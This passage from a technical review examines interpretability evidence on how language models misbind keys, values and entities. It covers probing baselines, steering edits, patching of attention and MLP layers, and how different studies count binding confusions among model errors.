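Karim and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 2 per cent, because there are about 50 candidate words. This standard is lenient because each text assigns only two or three of those words to keys. Guessing among the assigned words, the baseline in *Legible Failures*, would give 50 per cent in the first task and 33 per cent in the second. Only the easiest condition clearly exceeds that baseline. The lower figures still mean that the final state contains some information about the right word, but they don't show that the model has tied that word to the key in the question.

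Even the 73.9 per cent is open to doubt, because the question always concerns the first key and a probe could succeed by detecting the first assigned word. Changing the question, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did, would test this. The contrast between the layers is easier to interpret. Whatever the probe reads seems to become readable at the last position only in the second half of the network, which fits a late lookup.

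### Whether the model could have used the information

These results are open to the usual objection that a model may not use the information a probe decodes. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may also respond to something that only correlates with the right answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers deleted decoded information from a model and found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much a task depends on that information.

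Ravulapalli and Chadha add a subtler problem. Suppose the right answer is "apple" in half of all texts and "bell" in the other half. A model always gives "apple" a score of 0, and gives "bell" a score of −1 when "bell" is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model then always answers "apple", and a probe on its internal state could find the right answer every time the model gets it wrong. But anyone who saw the two scores could also find the right answer every time. The information reached the output in full, and the model failed only because its bias towards "apple" was too strong.

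This matters for how Karim and colleagues describe their errors. They call the share of available information that the answer reflects routing efficiency:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the right value, H the hidden state and Y the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the state contains one bit about the right answer and the constant answer "apple" contains none, so η is 0 even though no information was lost between the state and the scores. A low η can therefore come from a faulty route from the state to the scores, a bias towards one word, or both.

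To separate these possibilities, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final state and another on its scores for the candidate words. If the model lost the binding between its final state and the scores, the first decoder should do better. On 193 wrong answers from the fully trained model, the first decoder was right in 14.0 per cent of cases and the second in 18.1 per cent, with no clear difference in their statistical fit. The test was weak, however, because each decoder had only 20 examples per word and faced new wording. Neither did much better than the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing among the six tasks stated in each text.

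Another comparison from the same study gives more support to the idea that the model had the answer. In a separate set of 272 errors, a probe at a selected layer identified the right word in 225. In 78 of these, the right word was a strong runner-up in the model's own output, with a probability of at least one sixth, the level expected if all six tasks in the text were equally likely. In the other 147, the model gave the right word a lower probability, even though the probe could read it.

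### Steering towards the decoded answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues tried to answer the objection by changing the state and letting the model finish. Let h be the state at the question's last token, e the task the model would name, and ĉ the task the probe decodes. If μ_c is the average state for task c in the training texts, the edited state is

h* = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_ĉ − μ_e) / ‖μ_ĉ − μ_e‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the state. When the probe and the model agree, the researchers leave the state unchanged. The only true answers the method uses are the labels in the training texts.

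They tested eight models on lists of six pairs followed by 256 tokens of code-like filler. Accuracy rose in all eight, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 6.6 to 28.0). The last three columns give the percentage of wrong answers that became right when the edit pointed towards the decoded task, in a random direction, or towards the true task.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repaired, decoded task | Repaired, random direction | Repaired, true task |
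|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 8 | 94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 7 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 5 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 18 | 100 |

A push of the same size in a random direction is not enough. Using the true task gives an upper limit on what an edit at that layer can achieve, and this limit is low in DeepSeek-Coder. The edit also made between 3 and 36 per cent of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe had misread the binding.

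The benefit of steering also depends on choosing the layer and strength for each model. In a second implementation that used the same layer for every model, steering repaired 24.5 to 59.3 per cent of failures in four Pythia models but at most 18.9 per cent in four small models from other families. Even using the true task repaired at most 37.8 per cent of failures in those four small models.

This only partly answers the objection. The edited direction evidently affects the answer, so what the probe reads is not wholly unrelated to the output. But the edit doesn't show that the model could have used its own weaker signal, because the experimenter takes the word the probe predicts and writes it strongly into the model's state. If the probe is often right, accuracy will rise whether or not the model used the original signal at all.

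Results from earlier in training support this reading. After 8,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1.4B gave 298 wrong answers in Ravulapalli and Chadha's test. Steering towards the true task repaired 239 of them, and steering towards the decoded task repaired 56. The two edits are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong in at least 183 (239 − 56) of the cases that steering towards the true task repaired. In those cases, steering produced the right answer even though the probe had not found it in the state. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the model already held the answer.

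Guo and colleagues make the same reservation about their own steering test, which uses the known current value. At the final layer, the targeted edit changed the type of error more often than a random edit of equal size, by 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. In the middle layers, the difference was close to zero.

A stricter test would strengthen whatever signal is already present, without using a probe to choose the word. Ravulapalli and colleagues come closest to this by measuring how strongly the output responds to small changes along the binding direction. The response was no weaker on wrong answers than on right ones, so the direction still affects the output when the model fails. They have no explanation for why the model gives the wrong word.

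*Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (Ootani, 2026) provides a clearer case in very small networks. Models with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters received descriptions of a left and a right object, each with a colour and a shape. Training left out one type of question, such as the shape of the right object, and the models then failed on it. When the facts arrived as a simple numerical code, the correct shape remained readable in the residual stream, but changing the other object in the input affected the answer more than changing the object in question. When the facts arrived as words, the correct answer was not readable at the last position. Both kinds of failure therefore exist, at least in toy networks facing a type of question they were never trained on.

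### Attention heads or MLPs

If the right word reaches the last position but the model still gives the wrong one, something else must have favoured the wrong word. To find which components did this, Karim and colleagues used texts with random filler, which the models answered correctly, and texts whose filler repeated the competing word. The keys, words and positions were the same in both. They copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP at a time from the successful run into the failed one. The table shows the highest and lowest percentage of the margin between the right word and the competing word that this recovered in the last eight layers of each model.

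| Model | Attention, highest | Attention, lowest | MLP, highest | MLP, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18 | −4 | 8 | −20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23 | −4 | 7 | −10 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 36 | −9 | 2 | −19 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the right binding and late MLPs corrupt it. The attention result is fairly clear, although concentrated in a few layers. The MLP results vary in sign from layer to layer, and the negative ones are easy to misread. A value of −20 means that the failed run's own MLP output was more favourable to the right word than the output that replaced it. Perhaps these MLPs dampen whichever word attention has just promoted, including the right word, and do so more when attention has promoted it strongly. The patch does not show that the MLPs caused the failures. Removing their output from the failed runs would be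 a better test.

The result is still evidence against blaming lookup heads alone. In Qwen, the last MLP changed the margin by about as much as the most influential attention layer, so a head can retrieve the right word without determining the answer. In Guo and colleagues' repair of Qwen2.5-7B, copying a late MLP's output from the successful run closed 13.2 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 36.0 per cent for attention heads. The MLPs helped in that experiment, possibly by passing on what the heads had already retrieved. In both experiments, attention had the larger influence, and the direction of the smaller MLP effect depended on the model and the layer.

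Heads can also have opposing effects. In Gemma-2-2b-it, on the task that asks for a key's first word, Karim and colleagues disabled individual heads in the failed runs. Disabling one head in layer 25 raised the right word's margin over its competitor by 0.51 logits, while disabling one in layer 22 lowered it by 0.32. They call the layer 25 head a misbinding head and the layer 22 head an "anti-recency" head. These names depend on the question, because a head that favours recent words does harm when the question asks for the first word but could prevent old-value errors when it asks for the latest.

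### Restating the binding near the question

Karim and colleagues also inserted the correct pairing once every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler. With two keys and 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. On the three-word task at the same length, accuracy rose from 0 to 76.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.3 to 91.5 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 44.0 to 96.8 per cent for Gemma-2-2b-it.

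These gains show that the models understand the question and can answer it when the evidence is close. They don't show whether the models had lost the original binding or failed to use it, because the new copy would help equally in either case. Repeating the format might also help by itself. Karim and colleagues designed controls with irrelevant and wrong restatements but report results only for correct restatements.

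Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a version that controls for content. They decoded the pairing with a probe and wrote it into the prompt before the question, without using the true answer. Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average across six models, while inserting a wrong pairing in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points, so the content of the restatement matters. DeepSeek-Coder gained the most, 40.7 points, even though the probe in the main experiment had done barely better than chance on its failures. The conditions must have differed in some way that affects how well a probe can read the pairing.

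Restating the binding does not always work. With 2,048 tokens of filler on the three-word task, it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy only from 0 to 0.3 per cent. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer answering with a candidate word at all, but that is only part of the problem. Even among the candidates, the right word scored an average of 1.35 logits below its strongest competitor, compared with 4.02 before the restatement. The restated pairing was never far from the question, so distance from the evidence cannot explain this failure.

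## What share of wrong answers are binding confusions

Researchers have reported that from 1 to 100 per cent of a model's wrong answers are binding confusions. Much of this range arises because they counted different errors. Some counted only old values of the right entity, some only values of another entity, and some any wrong word from a fixed list.

The table gives the main figures. The row on long filler comes from Karim and colleagues, the row on decoy sentences comes from Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, and the rest come from Guo and colleagues. "About" marks error counts calculated from rounded accuracies.

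| Task | Model | Errors | What counts as a confusion | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes task | not named | about 316 | whole answer equals an earlier state of the same box | 25.9 |
| BABILong | not named | about 646 | whole answer equals an earlier state of the same entity | 1.4 |
| RULER variable tracking | not named | not stated | answer includes a value from another chain | 99.5 |
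| Preference dialogues | Qwen2.5-7B | 729 | old value of the right preference | 80.8 |
| Preference dialogues | Qwen2.5-7B | 729 | value of a different preference | 10.4 |
| Preference dialogues with an outdated mention | GPT-4o | 31 | value of a different preference | 100 |
| ICF-Bench, free answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | old preference | 82.1 |
| ICF-Bench, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | about 228 | old preference | 29.4 |
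| Keys and words in long filler | four small models | about 4 to 799 | any wrong word from a list of about 50 | 53.9–100 |
| One fact among decoy sentences | GPT-4o | 6 | value from a decoy sentence | 100 |
| Logs with 2,048 operations | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | earlier content of the same slot | 59 |

### Exact matches on three benchmarks

The first three rows come from tests that other researchers built. Guo and colleagues used 600 items from the boxes task and 1,200 from BABILong, which hides short stories about people and objects in long stretches of other text. They also used 400 items from RULER's variable-tracking test, where the model must follow chains of assignments such as "b = 8, q = b".

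The paper does not name the tested model, so it is unclear what kind of model the figures describe. The model answered 47.3 per cent of the boxes items and 46.2 per cent of the BABILong items correctly, and it found 36.7 per cent of the variables it should have listed on RULER.

On the boxes task, an error counts as a confusion only if the whole answer matches an earlier state of the same box. Suppose Box A holds the apple, and Box B starts with the bell and the coin. The text then removes the bell from Box B and adds the drum, so the right answer for Box B is "coin, drum".

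| Wrong answer | Counted? | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| bell, coin | yes | the model repeated the original contents |
| coin | yes | the model gave the contents after the removal, or just left out the drum |
| bell, coin, drum | no | the model added an old object to the right answer |
| apple, coin | no | the model took an object from Box A |

The 25.9 per cent figure excludes any answer with an object from another box, unless that object was once in the box in question. It also excludes every error about a box that no operation had affected, because such a box has no earlier state, but it includes some answers that are merely incomplete. Nobody has sorted the remaining 74 per cent of errors. Some are probably misbindings, since CodeLlama-13B sometimes added objects from adjacent boxes in Tang and colleagues' tests.

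The BABILong figure has the same limitation. Only about nine of the 646 errors matched an earlier state of the right entity, but that count would not include answers that gave another person's location.

The RULER definition is much looser. The answer is a list, and the whole answer counts as a confusion if it includes even one item from another chain. Variables picked at random would often produce an answer that meets this definition too.

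The three shares average 42 per cent, but this average mixes two definitions and describes no actual task. Even the two tests with the same definition don't combine well. Their combined share is 9.5 per cent, partly because Guo and colleagues used twice as many BABILong items as items from the other test. With equal numbers of items, it would have been about 13.5 per cent.

### Naming no candidate or the wrong one

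Karim and colleagues separate two ways of failing. Each of their questions has a set C of about 50 candidate words, one of which, V, is correct. The model may output something outside the set, such as a punctuation mark, or it may output the wrong candidate. If z(x) is the logit of token x, two margins distinguish these cases:

GateGap = max_{v ∈ C} z(v) − max_{x ∉ C} z(x)

ValueGap = z(V) − max_{v ∈ C, v ≠ V} z(v)

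The model outputs a candidate if GateGap is positive, and the right candidate has a higher logit than every other candidate if ValueGap is positive. Suppose the right word, "bell", has a logit of 6, "coin" has 7, and the highest-scoring token outside the candidate set, a line break, has 5. Then GateGap is 7 − 5 = 2 and ValueGap is 6 − 7 = −1, so the model outputs "coin". If the line break had a logit of 8, GateGap would be −1 and the model would output the line break.

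The next table shows how many errors were wrong candidates. Each row covers 800 trials. One task asks for the first of two keys, and the other asks for the first of three words assigned to one key.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Errors (about) | Wrong candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | two keys | 256 | 714 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | three words | 256 | 766 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | two keys | 256 | 579 | 59.8 |
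| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | three words | 256 | 751 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | two keys | 256 | 4 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | three words | 256 | 159 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | two keys | 2,048 | 492 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | three words | 2,048 | 799 | 53.9 |

The 100 per cent for Gemma is based on about four errors. None of these shares measures how often a model misbinds, because 48 of the candidates are extra words, drawn from a pool, that the text does not assign to any key. Karim and colleagues do not report how often the wrong candidate was a word that the text had assigned. In the three-word task, the strongest competitors are later values of the right key. The question asks for the earliest value, so returning a later one is neither a misbinding nor an old-value error.

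When an error fails both tests, with GateGap and ValueGap both negative, the split counts it only as a failure to name a candidate. This affects Llama's result on the three-word task, where the right word had the highest score among the candidates in only 1.4 per cent of trials. Most of the errors in which Llama named no candidate would therefore still have been errors if it had been limited to the candidates.

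The opposite happened when the text had a single key and the filler repeated a decoy word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word above every other candidate in 90.7 per cent of trials but gave it as the answer in only 24.0 per cent. In most of these errors, the model ranked the right word above the decoy but wrote neither.

The high shares partly reflect the choice of filler. Karim and colleagues used filler that repeated the competing word to induce wrong-candidate errors. For Qwen2.5-3B on the two-key task with 512 tokens of this filler, these errors made up 97.7 per cent of the total. When the filler repeated a single neutral token instead, the share was 1.3 per cent. Accuracy was close to zero in both cases, so it did not reflect this difference.

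The share of errors that are confusions can also change while the number of confusions stays the same. Karim and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9b-it a more natural task, with questions about notes and answer options in random order. Without filler, the model was right in 33 per cent of cases, abstained in 49 per cent and chose a wrong option in 18 per cent. With 2,048 tokens of filler, it was right in 82 per cent, never abstained and again chose a wrong option in 18 per cent. Wrong choices rose from about a quarter of all errors to all of them only because the model stopped abstaining.

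### The same model on different dialogues

In Guo and colleagues' 1,200 preference dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B made 729 errors. It gave an old value of the right preference in 589, a value of a different preference in 76, and some other answer in 64. Old values made up 507 of the 525 errors (97 per cent) in the 600 dialogues where the user mentioned the old value again near the question, but only 82 of the 204 errors (40 per cent) in the 600 where the user did not.

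The mix of errors also differs between models that read the same text. In the test that moved an explicitly outdated mention closer to the question, GPT-4o misbound a value in only 31 of 1,200 dialogues, or 2.6 per cent, but those misbindings were its only errors. Qwen made 567 errors, of which 309, or 54 per cent, were old values.

In the overwrite test, 331 of Qwen's 333 errors were old values. But the test's texts updated only one variable, which leaves less room for misbinding, so this result is weak evidence of how common misbinding is elsewhere.

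### Free answers and multiple choice

Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on 783 questions about changed preferences from ICF-Bench, a benchmark for whether models stop using information that no longer applies. The model answered each question once in its own words and once by choosing from a list of options.

| Format | Correct | Old preference | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 543 | 197 | 43 |
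| Multiple choice | about 555 | about 67 | about 161 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, at 69.3 and 70.9 per cent, but answers giving old preferences fell from 82.1 to 29.4 per cent of errors. Guo and colleagues conclude that the options mask the retrieval of old values rather than prevent it. That is plausible, since the model was wrong about equally often. But with the options, the model also made 118 more errors of other kinds. The published totals don't show whether it failed on the same questions in both formats, so the options may have corrected some old-value errors and caused unrelated ones.

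The labels for the free answers are uncertain too, because GPT-4o classified 577 of the 783 responses. The combined method matched human labels on 36 of a sample of 40 responses. If 20 of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, the share of old preferences could be from 73.8 to 90.4 per cent, still far above the multiple-choice figure.

### Decoys with the same wording

Ghaffari and colleagues placed one fact among 100 to 1,000 sentences from a novel, along with several decoy sentences that gave different values in the same wording. GPT-4o had to work out from the context which value the question meant. It was right in all ten trials with 100 sentences and in eight of ten at each of the three longer lengths. All six wrong answers came from the decoys.

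Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share extends down to 54 per cent. Ghaffari and colleagues also point out that they did not observe attention in this experiment, so it does not show that attention caused the errors.

Another of their tests required models to cite the record that supported each answer. The text contained 300 short records, and in the hardest condition all had the same format. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong in four of 36 valid trials and cited the right record in 32. GPT-4.1 made two errors in 60 trials in this condition and one more when the records named people with the same surname, but it cited the right record every time. In these three trials, GPT-4.1 had apparently found the right record and still given a wrong answer. But the citation could come from a separate lookup, so the wrong answers may still have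 come from other records.

Some decoy tests don't measure confusion between entities. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence with a secret code and added decoys identical except for the number. Accuracy fell to 67 per cent with one decoy, 33 with two and 7 with five, in 15 trials each. Choosing a code at random would give 50, 33 and 17 per cent. The text gives no reason to prefer one code, so the model could hardly have done much better.

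### Pronouns and a second person

Pronouns are a more ordinary example of binding. Suppose a text says that a technician thought "they" had been having a bad day, and then that a customer felt energetic because "she" had slept deeply. The next sentence about the technician should use "they". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gautam and colleagues in which adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34 per cent. People make almost no errors on this task.

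If a model writes "she", the output is a misbinding, because "she" is the customer's pronoun. But the model may have repeated the most recent pronoun without looking up either person. If it writes "he", which neither person uses, the output is not a misbinding, and the model may have relied on a stereotype about technicians. When the customer's pronoun is "he", repeating the most recent pronoun and following the stereotype both produce "he", so the answer doesn't show which the model did.

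Trinley and colleagues studied ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used interchange interventions to measure how the models' choice between "he", "she" and "they" depends on the binding stated in the text, the most recent pronoun and the stereotype. They fitted a formula that adds a weight for each of these influences to the logit of the pronoun that influence predicts. Dropping the weight for the binding lowered the fit by no more than 0.024 and improved it in two models. Dropping the other two weights together usually lowered the fit the most.

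The study reports that the combination accounts for 91 to 99.5 per cent of model behaviour. Like the 95 per cent in *Mixing Mechanisms*, this figure measures the similarity between distributions, not a share of answers or errors. With only three pronouns to choose from, even poor formulas score high, and a formula using the binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that every wrong pronoun comes from a failed lookup, but it doesn't measure what share do.

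### Long logs and frontier models

Frontier models still make errors when a text contains enough changes that depend on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs for a warehouse and a software release system, each with 16 slots and one identifier per slot. An operation cycles the contents of two, three or four slots, but aborted operations and those in a test environment have no effect. After 2,048 operations, the model has to name the identifier in one slot. It can reason in writing but cannot run code.

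| Model | Correct, full log | Wrong identifier | No answer | Correct, final state given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 31 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 13 | 9 | 40 of 40 |

Both models could read the answer from a snapshot of the final state, so their errors came from working out that state. Of Opus's 22 errors, nine were missing answers because it reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens, and the other 13 all named an identifier that had once been in the slot. Guo and colleagues do not sort Sol's errors by type.

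The task makes the result for Opus almost inevitable, so it isn't strong evidence of old-value errors. In one log that Guo and colleagues describe, the right identifier moved 210 times in the last 1,530 or so operations. At that rate, the contents of a slot would change about 280 times over the whole log. Since there are only 16 identifiers, nearly all of them will have been in the slot at some point. Each wrong identifier is also currently in some other slot, so giving it as the answer is a misbinding too.

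Opus's written reasoning on that log suggests a different cause. Opus traced the slot's contents backwards through the 210 moves without an error, but then stayed at slot 8 when it should have gone to slot 14, and followed the wrong chain to the start of the log. The mistake came from misreading that one operation, about 1,500 lines before the end. The identifier Opus gave looks like a recent old value only because it had left the queried slot four lines before the end.

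Irrelevant operations seem to cause much of the difficulty. On four pilot logs, Sol got every answer wrong with the full log and every answer right after the researchers removed the operations that did not affect the answer. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that Sol can follow a long chain of relevant steps when there are no irrelevant ones among them.

In a second test, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus was right on 12 of 17 such logs, compared with 16 of 17 when every line stated its own effect. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Every wrong answer was again something the slot had held earlier.

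Other tasks produced no confusions in frontier models. Guo and colleagues asked four reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5) to make bookings and schedules after a series of changed requirements. The models failed on 17 of the 384 prompts that included the full history. All 17 were unusable outputs, technical failures or cut-off answers, and every readable decision was the best one available. The researchers used the newer GPT-6 Astra to check 50 of their dialogues, and it gave the right current value in all 50. They report no results for it on the long logs.

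### From wrong answers to lookup heads

Counting misbindings doesn't show which of the four stages described earlier failed. If a model loses every binding in the three-box text and picks one of the three objects at random, all its wrong answers will be misbindings, even though no lookup head selected the wrong address.

An answer can also match an old value by coincidence. In one of the booking tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a plan that would have been best under earlier requirements. That prompt contained only the current requirements, so the model can't have retrieved the old ones.

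Heads that do not look up an entity can also cause misbindings. In Qwen2.5-7B, Trinley and colleagues found one head that seemed to copy a recent pronoun. Disabling it raised accuracy from 46 to 90 per cent on 50 test items, while disabling a random head lowered accuracy by 5 points. They interpret this as competition between copying a recent word and retrieving the person's pronoun.

Errors that don't look like confusions may still come from a lookup head. If the head copies the right word too weakly, the model can output an unrelated token instead. Karim and colleagues would classify this error as naming no candidate, and most of the studies above would classify it as "other".

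The share of errors that lookup heads cause, L, depends on two quantities for each type of error:

L = Σ_e p_e · c_e

Here p_e is the share of all errors that are of type e, and c_e is the share of those errors that lookup heads caused. Studies of answers measure p_e. Estimating c_e requires interventions on wrong answers, which few researchers have done.

Guo and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M allow a rough estimate. The model gave an old value in 78 per cent of its 182 errors, and removing the heads linked to old values corrected 38.4 per cent of those old-value errors. If that figure stands in for c_e, these heads account for about 30 per cent of all errors (0.78 × 0.384). Removing random heads corrected 8.7 per cent of the old-value errors, and subtracting this from the 38.4 per cent lowers the estimate to about 23 per cent. The estimate could rise by up to 22 percentage points if the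 heads also caused the other 40 errors, which nobody tested.

Even this range assumes that a successful repair reveals the cause, and it comes from one very small model on one synthetic task.

The result also depends on which heads count as lookup heads. Guo and colleagues ranked Qwen2.5-7B's heads once by how often they copied the answer when a variable had one value, and once by how strongly they attended to the latest of several values. Only two of the top eight heads in the second ranking were among the top sixteen in the first, and across all heads the two rankings were practically uncorrelated (−0.021). Searching only for heads that copy a single value could therefore miss most of the heads that attend to the latest one.
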